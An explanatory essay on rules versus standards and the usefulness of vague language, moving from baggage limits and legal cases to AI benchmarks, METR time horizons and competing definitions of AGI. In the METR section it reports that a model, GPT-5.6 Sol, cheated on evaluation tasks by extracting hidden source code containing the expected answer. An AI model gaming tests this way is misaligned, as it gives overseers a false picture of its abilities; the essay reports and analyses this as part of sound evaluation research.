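An airline could avoid the losses at a 5 kg limit by instead asking passengers not to bring "unreasonably heavy" bags and letting its clerks decide which bags those are. Lawyers call the 5 kg limit a rule because it fixes in advance which bags are too heavy. They call the request a standard because somebody has to judge each case. A speed limit of 55 mph is likewise a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard.

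### The case for an exact rule

A passenger who knows the rule and owns a bathroom scale can tell before she leaves home whether she will have to pay. Under the vague standard, she has to guess what the clerk will think, so she may leave behind things she could have brought. A clerk can also apply the rule in a few seconds, and his supervisor can check the result by looking at the reading.

Exact rules leave less room for bias. A clerk who decides what is unreasonable can be stricter with passengers he dislikes, perhaps without noticing, and nobody could prove it from a single decision. If the rule exempts a 4 kg bag and he charges for it, he has plainly made a mistake. But he may still choose whose bags to weigh, just as police officers choose which of many speeding drivers to stop.

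Vague standards can also reward exaggeration. If a factory must take "reasonable" precautions, its owner has a motive to claim that further precautions would be ruinously expensive, and a regulator may be unable to check. If a rule instead requires every factory to fit a particular filter, the owner gains nothing by exaggerating the cost.

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how people can coordinate without talking. He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they had not agreed on a time or place. Many chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such choices focal points. People pick them because they expect others to pick them too.

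Exact lines often make good focal points. Schelling pointed out that two armies can keep to "no gas" more easily than to "some gas", because with "some" each side has to guess how much the other will tolerate. Round numbers also stand out, so airlines that weigh in kilograms could settle on 5 kg without discussing it, but would be unlikely to settle on 5.1 kg. That gives them a reason to prefer 5 kg.

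An exact limit also helps people commit to a goal. Someone who resolves to pack light can always add one more jumper, because a single jumper never seems to make a bag heavy. If she resolves to stay under 5 kg, she breaks her resolution as soon as a jumper takes the bag over that weight.

### Vehicles in the park

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart thought that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which a judge cannot decide from the words alone. Lon Fuller replied that a rule's purpose can matter even in the core. He imagined patriots who wanted to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but the council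 may not have meant to ban memorials.

The council could define a vehicle as anything with an engine larger than 50 cubic centimetres. That would settle the question about bicycles, but it would also keep out ambulances and let in electric cars, whose motors have no cubic capacity. A council writing in 1958 would probably not have thought of electric cars, but a judge applying the vague word today can ask whether they endanger people in the park.

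The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* describes a real case of this kind, *Garner v Burr* (1951). British law made it an offence to use a vehicle without pneumatic tyres on a road. Lawrence Burr put iron wheels on his chicken coop and towed it along a road with a tractor. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they did not think a chicken coop was a vehicle. The appeal court disagreed. The Lord Chief Justice accepted that a vehicle is primarily something that carries people or goods, and that the magistrates had not found that there was anything in the coop. But one purpose of the law was to protect road surfaces, and iron wheels could damage them even if the coop was empty.

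Two legal principles conflicted in this case: courts should follow Parliament's purpose in passing a law, and they should convict people only of offences that the law states clearly. The court protected the roads by following the purpose, but this was hard on Burr, who could not have been sure in advance that his coop was a vehicle. Parliament could have avoided this with a more exact phrase, such as "anything on wheels that a motor vehicle is pulling", but only if someone had thought of chicken coops or something similar.

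*The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication* (Endicott, 1997) argues that nobody can eliminate vagueness from law and suggests, more tentatively, that the cases vagueness leaves unsettled are not trivial or marginal. Endicott's book *Vagueness in Law* (2000) adds that the other resources lawyers use to interpret a law's words are commonly vague too. In Burr's case, for example, the purpose of "protecting road surfaces" does not specify how much wear counts as damage.

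An exact rule would sometimes defeat its own purpose. A law against neglecting children could state how many hours a parent may leave a child alone, but the right number depends on the child's age and health and on whether a neighbour can help, so a parent could obey the rule and still neglect the child. A vague duty of care lets a court that knows the circumstances decide, and it gives parents a reason to think about what the child needs instead of how close they are to the limit.

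Lipman (2025) points out in *Why is Language Vague?* that contracts also often use vague terms, requiring "appropriate care" or action "with all due speed". Parties who fear circumstances they cannot yet imagine may prefer to trust that the meaning of "appropriate" will become clear when those circumstances arise.

### Kaplow on how often a law applies

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow compares rules and standards by their costs. For him, the difference is that lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a court gives a standard its content afterwards.

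Suppose a lawmaker does not know whether a chemical is dangerous. She has to find out before she can write a rule about it. If she only requires people to handle chemicals with reasonable care, she saves that expense, but a court must investigate when a case arises, and so must any company that wants to know its duties in advance. Rules therefore tend to cost more to make than standards but less to apply. Which is cheaper overall depends largely on how often people will apply the law.

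Let a rule cost R to make and r each time someone applies it, and let a standard cost S to make and s each time. Over n cases, the rule is cheaper when

R + rn < S + sn

or, if s is greater than r,

n > (R − S) / (s − r)

Suppose an airline would have to spend $200,000 testing lockers and surveying passengers to find a good weight limit, and then $1 to weigh each bag. Training clerks to turn away unreasonably heavy bags instead would cost $10,000, but each bag would then cost $5 to check, because the clerks would have to look at it and argue with its owner.

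| Number of bags | Cost of the rule | Cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $210,000 | $60,000 |
| 47,500 | $247,500 | $247,500 |
| 1,000,000 | $1,200,000 | $5,010,000 |

A small airline should therefore use the standard, and a large one should use the rule. That changes if one of them leads to more mistakes. Suppose the rule gets two more bags in every hundred wrong than the clerks would, and each mistake costs $50. This adds $1 a bag to the cost of the rule and raises the break-even point to about 63,000 bags. If the rule gets ten more bags in every hundred wrong, it costs $6 a bag, and the standard is cheaper for any number of bags.

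Kaplow treats a law's complexity as a separate question from whether it is a rule or a standard, though people often assume that rules are crude and standards are subtle. An airline could write a detailed rule with different limits for each aircraft and seat, and its clerks could apply the standard crudely by turning away anything that looks big. Comparing a one-line rule with a carefully applied standard mixes up the two questions.

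The calculation also assumes that the cost of each case stays the same. Under a standard it may fall, because once a court has decided that a precaution is reasonable, later courts can follow the decision without investigating again. The standard then gradually turns into a set of rules. A rule's predictability is also worth less if the people it affects never learn what it requires.

### Lipman's puzzle

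The two sides in a court case usually want different outcomes, but Lipman, an economist, asks why people use vague words even when they want the same thing. He wonders why no society has adopted a language of exact terms, in which "tall" could mean "over 6 foot 2", with different figures for newborns and for basketball players.

In Lipman's model, a speaker observes a fact, such as someone's height, and chooses a word. A listener hears the word and acts, and both receive the same payoff. There may be far fewer words than heights. The language is precise if the speaker always uses the same word for the same height, and vague if her word for the same height sometimes varies, so that hearing "tall" only makes greater heights more likely.

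Lipman proves that a vague language of this kind never does better than the best precise one. A speaker who varies her words at random is in effect switching between several precise languages, so her average payoff is an average of their payoffs. An average cannot be higher than every value in it, so one of the precise languages must do at least as well.

Lipman's example is a speaker describing Mr X to a friend who has to collect him from an airport. The friend can see who is taller than whom but not anyone's exact height, and may approach only one person. He shows that in the best language with two words, "tall" means above the median height and "short" means below it. The friend then approaches the tallest person on hearing "tall" and the shortest on hearing "short".

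Suppose two strangers are waiting with Mr X, and heights are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If Mr X's height is h, the chance that both strangers are shorter is h², and the chance that both are taller is (1 − h)². The friend's chance of finding him is

∫ h² dh from ½ to 1 + ∫ (1 − h)² dh from 0 to ½ = 7/12, or about 58%

Now let the speaker be vague and call Mr X "tall" with probability h and "short" otherwise. The chance becomes

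∫ [h × h² + (1 − h) × (1 − h)²] dh from 0 to 1 = ½

The vague words work better than guessing, which would succeed a third of the time, but worse than the sharp ones. Lipman also describes a stable arrangement in which one word covers middling heights and the other covers both extremes, so a friend who hears the second word has to guess between the tallest and the shortest person. This arrangement succeeds about 43% of the time.

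The median is the best cut-off here because of the task. If the friend had to buy Mr X a coat, another cut-off would probably be more useful.

Lipman argues that speakers could use an exact cut-off for "tall" even if they cannot see exact heights, because the cut-off could apply to what they believe about a height. If "tall" has to suit both babies and basketball players, each group can have its own cut-off. These cut-offs may be hard to remember, but anyone who objects on that ground has to show that a vague meaning is easier to remember, and Lipman knows of no model that shows this.

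Vagueness may instead come from how people learn words. The philosopher Mark Sainsbury thinks we learn a word from its central cases and work outwards. A newcomer who hears people of 5 foot 5 called short and people of 6 foot 6 called tall would never discover exactly where the line was, so a precise word would become vague as it passed from one generation to the next. Lipman finds this plausible for "nice" or "red", but not for height, where the newcomer could use a dictionary and a tape measure. In *Lipman's Puzzle Revisited*, Franke argues that some vagueness across a population is natural because people learn words and perceive things differently. That would explain why vagueness persists even if it does not help anyone.

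Lipman thinks vagueness is obviously useful, and he does not want us to replace our vague words. He thinks the standard models must leave something out. They assume that people have exact beliefs and only have to choose words for them, but he suspects that people "have a vague view of the world" to begin with.

### What "around 40" can convey

In *Explaining vague language*, Égré and Spector (2024) reply that Lipman defines vagueness wrongly. A mathematician who switches at random between "x ≤ y" and "y ≥ x" is not being vague, because both formulas have the same exact meaning. They call a word vague if its meaning contains an open value. For example, "around 40" means "within some distance of 40", where the distance is left open. A speaker can use such a word in a perfectly regular way.

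They then describe a case in which the vague phrase is more informative. A speaker thinks about 40 people came to an event but can rule out only 0 and 80. For simplicity, attendance is always a multiple of ten. The listener starts with no idea of the number and works out how likely each number is from what she hears.

| Attendance | Speaker's belief | Listener after "between 10 and 70" | Listener after "around 40" |
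|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 30 or 50 (each) | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 20 or 60 (each) | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 10 or 70 (each) | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 0 or 80 (each) | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

"Around 40" favours 40 because 40 is in the speaker's range however narrow it is, while 70 is in it only if the range is wide. Égré and Spector use a standard measure of how far the listener's probabilities are from the speaker's, which is zero when they match. The result is 0.89 for "between 10 and 70" and 0.65 for "around 40". A narrower range such as "between 30 and 50" would be worse than either, because it would rule out numbers that the speaker thinks possible.

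The comparison leaves out statements such as "probably 40, with a 16% chance each of 30 and 50". Lipman replies that if speakers could describe their beliefs this way without extra effort, a precise language would again do at least as well as a vague one. Égré and Spector accept that such statements are cumbersome and that a full theory should account for the effort they take. Both sides therefore agree that the benefit of "around 40" depends on how much effort it takes to be exact. It also depends on the speaker's uncertainty, because someone who had counted 43 people should just say "43".

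In *Vague language and context dependence*, Lim and Wu count a word as vague if its use depends on context. They find that the best languages in many ordinary conversations are vague in this sense, and that people in laboratory experiments can use such language effectively. But a word whose use depends on context can still have an exact cut-off in each context, so these results do not show that borderline cases are useful.

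### Vagueness between people with different interests

Lipman sets aside speakers who want to hide something. He notes that economists have shown that people whose interests differ sometimes benefit from noisy communication, which one can interpret as vagueness. An invented case shows how this can happen.

A clerk without a scale must decide what to do with a passenger's bag. Half of all bags are light. The table shows how much each outcome is worth to each person.

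| | Cabin | Free check-in at the gate | Hold, with a fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger with a light bag | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Passenger with a heavy bag | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Clerk, if the bag is light | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Clerk, if the bag is heavy | 0 | 2 | 3 |

If the clerk always understood "it's light" and believed it, he would allow those bags in the cabin and charge everyone else. Passengers with heavy bags would then say it too, because they prefer the cabin to a fee. The clerk would learn nothing from the words, and he would check in every bag at the gate.

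Now suppose passengers use a looser phrase, which the clerk recognises as a claim about weight only 40% of the time. Passengers with light bags still use it, because a 40% chance of the cabin is better than none. Passengers with heavy bags keep quiet, because they prefer the gate to the cabin. When the clerk recognises no claim, the bag may be heavy or he may have missed a claim that it was light, and the gate is still his best choice. His average payoff rises from 2 to 2.2, and passengers with light bags go from 0 to 0.8. Those with heavy bags lose nothing, because the clerk can no longer be sure that a passenger who makes no claim has a heavy bag.

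This works only because the passengers and the clerk want different things. If everyone wanted light bags in the cabin and heavy ones in the hold, the clearer phrase would be better.

### Experiments with squares of dots

Van Deemter argues in *Vagueness facilitates search* that vague words can also make things easier to find, and that theories in which words apply to a greater or lesser degree explain this best. For instance, someone looking for "the heavy suitcase" in a storeroom can start with the heaviest and work down. If she and the owner draw the line at slightly different weights, she will still reach the right suitcase fairly soon. But she could search in the same order if the owner had said "over 20 kg", so the advantage may come from ranking the suitcases by weight rather than from vagueness.

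In *The utility of vagueness*, Green and van Deemter report experiments designed to separate vagueness from what usually comes with it. In one, people had to choose quickly between two squares filled with dots. They were faster and more accurate when told "Choose the square with many dots" than when told "Choose the square with 45 dots". This advantage shrank as the difference between the squares grew.

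The vague instruction, however, also avoided a number. The next experiment therefore used three squares and four kinds of instruction.

| | Exact | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| With a number | "16 dots" | "about 20 dots" |
| Without a number | "the fewest dots" | "few dots" |

People responded faster to the instructions without numbers, and vagueness made no further difference. "The fewest dots" is exact, but people can follow it without counting to 16.

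In a fourth experiment, with 38 people, every instruction contained a number. In some, people had to match the number ("6 dots" or "about 10 dots"), and in others they had to compare against it ("fewer than 20 dots" or "far fewer than 20 dots"). People were faster at comparing than matching, and vagueness had no reliable effect overall. They responded slightly faster to "far fewer than 20" than to "fewer than 20", but this may be because only one square fitted the vague phrase, while two could fit the exact one.

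Green and van Deemter review more experiments in *The Elusive Benefits of Vagueness* (2019) and again attribute the benefits of vague words to other things that come with them. Participants in these experiments chose among dots on a screen, so the tasks don't test whether vague words help people negotiate or cope with unforeseen cases. The results do suggest that someone who wants a bag chosen quickly should ask for the lightest one, which requires neither a vague word nor a cut-off.

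### Sherman Kent and official meanings for "probable"

In March 1951, American intelligence analysts reported that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, one of the people responsible for the report, what odds they had meant. Kent (1964) recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording, and their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

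Kent and a colleague tried to fix the meanings of such phrases. They began with 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but decided that analysts' evidence could not support such fine distinctions. They then started from the numbers instead and settled on five grades.

| Phrase | Chance | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 87% to 99% |
| Probable | 75% | 63% to 87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 40% to 60% |
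| Probably not | 30% | 20% to 40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2% to 12% |

They reserved "possible", with no adjective, for events whose chances nobody could estimate. The scheme has gaps, since it has no phrase for a 15% chance. Kent qualified the margins with "about", so the edges of his grades were also approximate.

Some colleagues liked the table and pinned it to their walls, while others laughed at it. Kent called his most determined opponents "poets", and one of them accused him of giving language "a bogus precision". He admitted that they had one strong argument, that many readers also read loosely and would miss the exact meaning however carefully the analysts wrote. Analysts also kept adding synonyms, and "we believe" and "likely" came to mean the same as "probable". The CIA's later introduction to Kent's essay says that his efforts "did not prevail", although American intelligence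 reports eventually carried a key that translated the words into ranges.

The need for such a key varied from word to word. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* surveyed how people understood these terms and found general agreement about "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about others.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has used official ranges on a larger scale. In its reports, "likely" means a chance of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues reported that ordinary readers, given sentences from the reports, took these terms to mean figures closer to 50% than the panel intended, and that the figures varied with the readers' views on climate change. A 2014 study found the same tendency towards 50% in samples from 24 countries. In both studies, readers came closer to the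 official meanings when the range appeared beside the word in the sentence.

Sorensen's view of stipulation would predict this. The panel can announce that "very likely" means at least 90%, but readers go on using the meaning they already have for the phrase. Printing the number next to the phrase works better because readers don't have to remember a special definition.

Kent's five grades also discard information, as any cut-offs do. A common way to score a forecast is to take the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is

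p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

Lower scores are better, and rounding a true chance of p to q adds (p − q)² to the expected score. If the true chance is 80%, rounding it to Kent's 75% raises the expected score from 0.16 to 0.1625, which hardly matters. If the true chance is 1%, rounding it to 7% raises the expected score from 0.0099 to 0.0135, an increase of more than a third.

These losses are real only if forecasters can tell 1% from 7%. Otherwise the extra detail is noise, and rounding may even help. Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), using 888,328 forecasts from a tournament about world politics. They rounded the forecasts to a few categories like those in official vocabularies and compared the scores before and after. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, and this result did not depend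 on extreme probabilities or short-term forecasts.

Tournament questions have clear answers by a fixed date, but many questions in intelligence work do not, so analysts may have less detail to lose. Still, the result counts against Kent's table as well as the poets, because his grades would have discarded distinctions that forecasters can make. An analyst can preserve those distinctions by stating the number, as Kent did when the official asked him what "serious possibility" meant.

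## AI benchmarks and definitions of general intelligence

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. People use it to replace the question of how intelligent an AI system is with one that has a numerical answer. The designers have to choose the tasks, the scoring method and the test conditions, and somebody must then decide what score counts as a pass. Each of these decisions can change which system looks more intelligent, or whether any system looks intelligent at all.

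### Which tasks count

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover them by experimenting. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely only on basic ideas, such as that objects persist and things fall. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says the games are designed to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, not how much it already knows.

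In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis announced GDPx, a benchmark with very different tasks. They imitate long pieces of professional work in 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law. According to a Turkish news report, Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon second with 10.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra third with 9.6%. Every model scored zero in law. By contrast, Astra has scored as high as 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3.

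Astra moves into first place on GDPx if we leave out cybersecurity, biology and alignment (roughly, whether a system keeps to its instructions). SemiAnalysis thinks safety filters lowered the scores of Astra and Opus in those fields. A refusal doesn't show that a model couldn't have answered, so someone who wants to know how much biology it understands should ignore refusals, but a company looking for a biology assistant should count them as failures because they leave the work undone.

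### How to score a game

ARC-AGI-3 rewards players for needing few moves. For each level of a game,

level score = (human moves / AI moves)²

up to a maximum of 1. If the human figure is 10, an AI that takes 20 moves scores 25% and one that takes 50 scores 4%. The testers stop a run at about five times the human figure, to limit the cost. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last contributes 5/15.

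Suppose agent A matches the human move count on the first three of five levels and fails the other two, while agent B finishes all five but takes twice as many moves as a human.

| | Score without squaring | Score with squaring |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 40% | 40% |
| Agent B | 50% | 25% |

ARC Prize squares the ratio because it thinks half marks would be too generous to a player who needed twice as many moves. That is reasonable if intelligence is efficiency at learning, but someone who mainly wanted a system that completes its tasks would prefer B.

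The human figure is also a choice, and ARC Prize has described it in different ways. One passage of the 2026 paper defines it as the second-best result among ten testers on each level, and another as an "upper-median" attempt. ARC Prize's later account, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, uses the median among the people who completed the level. If the second-best tester needed 10 moves and the median tester 15, an AI that took 20 would score 25% against the second-best tester and 56% against the median.

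ARC Prize also says that humans can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game solved it, so a typical person may not solve them all. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones that ARC Prize uses to rank AI systems. OpenAI has an interest in making the human standard look lower, but its estimate is consistent with how ARC Prize chose the games.

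### What the system may remember

A language model needs software, called a harness, to show it each frame of the game and carry out its moves. In September 2026 ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses and published both sets of results together. The settings in the table control how much the model reasons before it answers.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
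| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both columns show the same model playing the same games, and the setups differ mainly in memory. With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its private reasoning from earlier moves, and the software condenses a long history so that the model doesn't have to manage it through notes.

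OpenAI had complained about this in late July, after its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. When OpenAI let Sol keep its reasoning and summarised the history, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

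News reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these figures come from different harnesses, though TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. With the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large improvement.

ARC Prize had good reason to be wary of elaborate harnesses. In one of its trials, a harness that researchers had built around a few of the games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. Much of the intelligence behind the 97.1% was the researchers' own. This worry applies less to the Provider Adapter, because it adds features that OpenAI already uses in its ordinary products, not strategies for these games.

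The comparison with people also favours allowing some memory, because the human testers had no notepad but could remember what they had just been thinking. But a shared minimal harness makes it easier to compare companies' models, and ARC Prize believes that a generally intelligent system should be able to cope with one. It now publishes both scores. The 99.9% is more useful to a buyer who will use OpenAI's own software, and the 62.7% to someone comparing Astra with a rival.

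### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reports results in hours instead of percentages. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon, which takes four steps to calculate.

1. They time skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software.
2. They have an AI model attempt the same tasks.
3. They fit a curve that shows how the model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer.
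4. They find the length of task at which the curve crosses 50%.

On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, which AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) rounds to 4 hours 50. This means that the model has an estimated 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person 4 hours 49 minutes, however quickly the model does it. It does not mean that the model can work alone for that long.

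METR also published an 80% horizon for the model, which was only 27 minutes. From these two figures we can reconstruct the rest of the curve. METR uses a logistic curve, on which the odds of success are

odds = (h / t)^k

Here t is the time a person takes, h is the 50% horizon, and k determines how steeply the success rate falls. A success rate of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, so 4 = (289 / 27)^k with both times in minutes, which gives k of about 0.58.

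| Success rate required | Length of task for a person |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 60% | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | about 7 minutes |
| 99% | about 7 seconds |

The last row is unreliable because it comes from the far end of a fitted curve, but the table shows how much the horizon depends on the pass mark. There is a good statistical reason for using 50%, since the middle of the curve is the easiest part to estimate. That mark may also be useful to a programmer who can check the model's work and try again, but someone who wants to leave the model unsupervised needs a much higher success rate, which means a much shorter horizon.

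The scoring can matter even more. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon three times, treating these attempts differently each time.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
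|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense if we want to know whether the model can write the program. But finding the hidden answer also takes skill, which matters to someone worried about a model breaking out of its restrictions. Leaving the attempts out, which may look like a neutral compromise, left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR did not regard any of the three figures as robust.

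Wide intervals are a problem even without cheating. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. To find the upper limit of a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and it had too few of them to tell whether the limit was closer to 5 hours or 66.

### Horizons on real work

A precise time horizon on METR's tasks could still be a poor guide to other work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are too artificial and that the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative. He draws partly on METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work: all can be scored automatically, none involves other agents, few require conserving a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes.

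Companies have begun to publish results for real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That suggests a 50% horizon of about three hours or less, whereas METR's lowest estimate for Sol in June was 11.3 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such data as evidence that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI systems can do at work.

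OpenAI estimated these success rates itself, and its tasks are not a random sample of all research, so the two horizons are not strictly comparable. The figures for particular kinds of work are a bigger problem for the idea of a single horizon. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If success varies this much with the kind of work, the average depends on the mix of tasks, just as an IQ score depends on the weights.

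METR has tried to include tasks that are less artificial. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented its latest evaluations in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

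No computer can check whether a new test is useful, so METR had to rely on its staff's opinion. The benchmark now covers more of what people mean by intelligence, but two competent judges could disagree about some of the scores. To keep scoring fully automatic, METR would have had to continue leaving such work out.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

The scoring method can also make gradual progress look abrupt. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) described tasks on which small models scored close to zero or no better than chance, but models beyond a certain size did much better. This alarmed some researchers because it suggested that nobody could predict what the next model would be able to do.

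Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a model earns a mark on a ten-step task only if it gets every step right. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of earning the mark is p^10.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of getting all ten right |
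|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 3% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

A model that improves from 0.50 to 0.70 still seems unable to do the task, while one that improves from 0.90 to 0.99 seems to have suddenly learned it. When Schaeffer and his co-authors rescored arithmetic answers with partial credit, the improvement looked smooth. They also made image-recognition models appear to improve suddenly by scoring them more harshly.

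Later work showed that this explanation does not cover every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text in training. On some tasks, models performed at chance until their predictions reached a certain quality, and then improved, even when measured with a continuous score. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that extra training on a task made the improvement appear in weaker models. This made it possible to predict, to some extent, when stronger models would improve without the extra training.

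An all-or-nothing score can still be informative. If a program must complete ten steps to pay someone's wages, getting nine of them right may leave the employee unpaid. A jump from 35% to 90% in the success rate on the whole task therefore matters to the employer, even if accuracy on each step improved gradually. Accuracy on each step is more useful for forecasting the next model, and the whole-task score is more useful for deciding whether to use the current one.

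### Drawing a line for general intelligence

"Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, usually means an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. People can disagree about what that range includes and how much of it a system must cover, so several people and organisations have tried to set an exact threshold.

The forecasting website Metaculus needs one to decide when a prediction has come true. For its question about a "weakly general" system, a single system must do all of the following:

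- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, of the kind that would have won the silver medal in a chatbot contest called the Loebner Prize;
- score at least 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to;
- do as well on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance test, as a student at the 75th percentile;
- learn to explore every room of the first level of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

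A separate, harder question about the first "general AI system" requires the system to pass a two-hour Turing test and assemble a complicated model car, among other things.

These criteria end arguments about whether a system that fails the video game is close enough, because a system must pass every part. Oddly, a system could prove new mathematical theorems and still not count as weakly general because nobody had tested it on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The criteria also leave room for disagreement about how expert the judges of the Turing test should be, or whether a robot assembled the car "satisfactorily".

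*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It measures this by averaging scores for ten equally weighted abilities drawn from a psychological theory of human intelligence, including mathematics, reasoning, visual processing, speed and long-term memory storage. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 about 57%.

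With this definition, two people who disagree about whether GPT-5 is "nearly" AGI can find out where they differ, but they then disagree about the weights instead. A system that got full marks on everything except storing memories would score 90%, although it could not learn a colleague's name. Under Metaculus's approach, that system would fail outright. Weighting the abilities equally is a choice, as it was for the two applicants to the school, and a theory of human abilities may not suit machines.

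OpenAI and Microsoft had a commercial reason to define AGI, because some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were to end when OpenAI achieved it. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have reached AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its early investors.

Profit is much easier to measure than intelligence, but it is a poor proxy for it. A mediocre system with no competitors could earn a fortune, while a brilliant one would earn nothing if its owner gave it away. The figure was useful to the companies because their dispute was about money, and they could use it to estimate roughly how much Microsoft would receive before its rights changed.

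OpenAI and Microsoft later replaced this rule with a standard. Under an agreement announced in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. The companies also made less depend on the definition of AGI. Microsoft would keep access to OpenAI's models until 2032 even if the panel confirmed such a claim, and in April 2026 the companies announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 whatever progress its technology made.

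### Passing the test without earning the name

Astra reached a threshold set in advance. The 2026 paper had defined beating ARC-AGI-3 as matching human efficiency, on average, in private games the AI had never seen. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might later date the creation of AGI to about this time and perhaps to this model (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*).

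ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but did not claim that Astra was AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its games test only a narrow selection of skills, and they have fixed rules and clear goals, which much of life lacks. ARC Prize also says it made clear when it released the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

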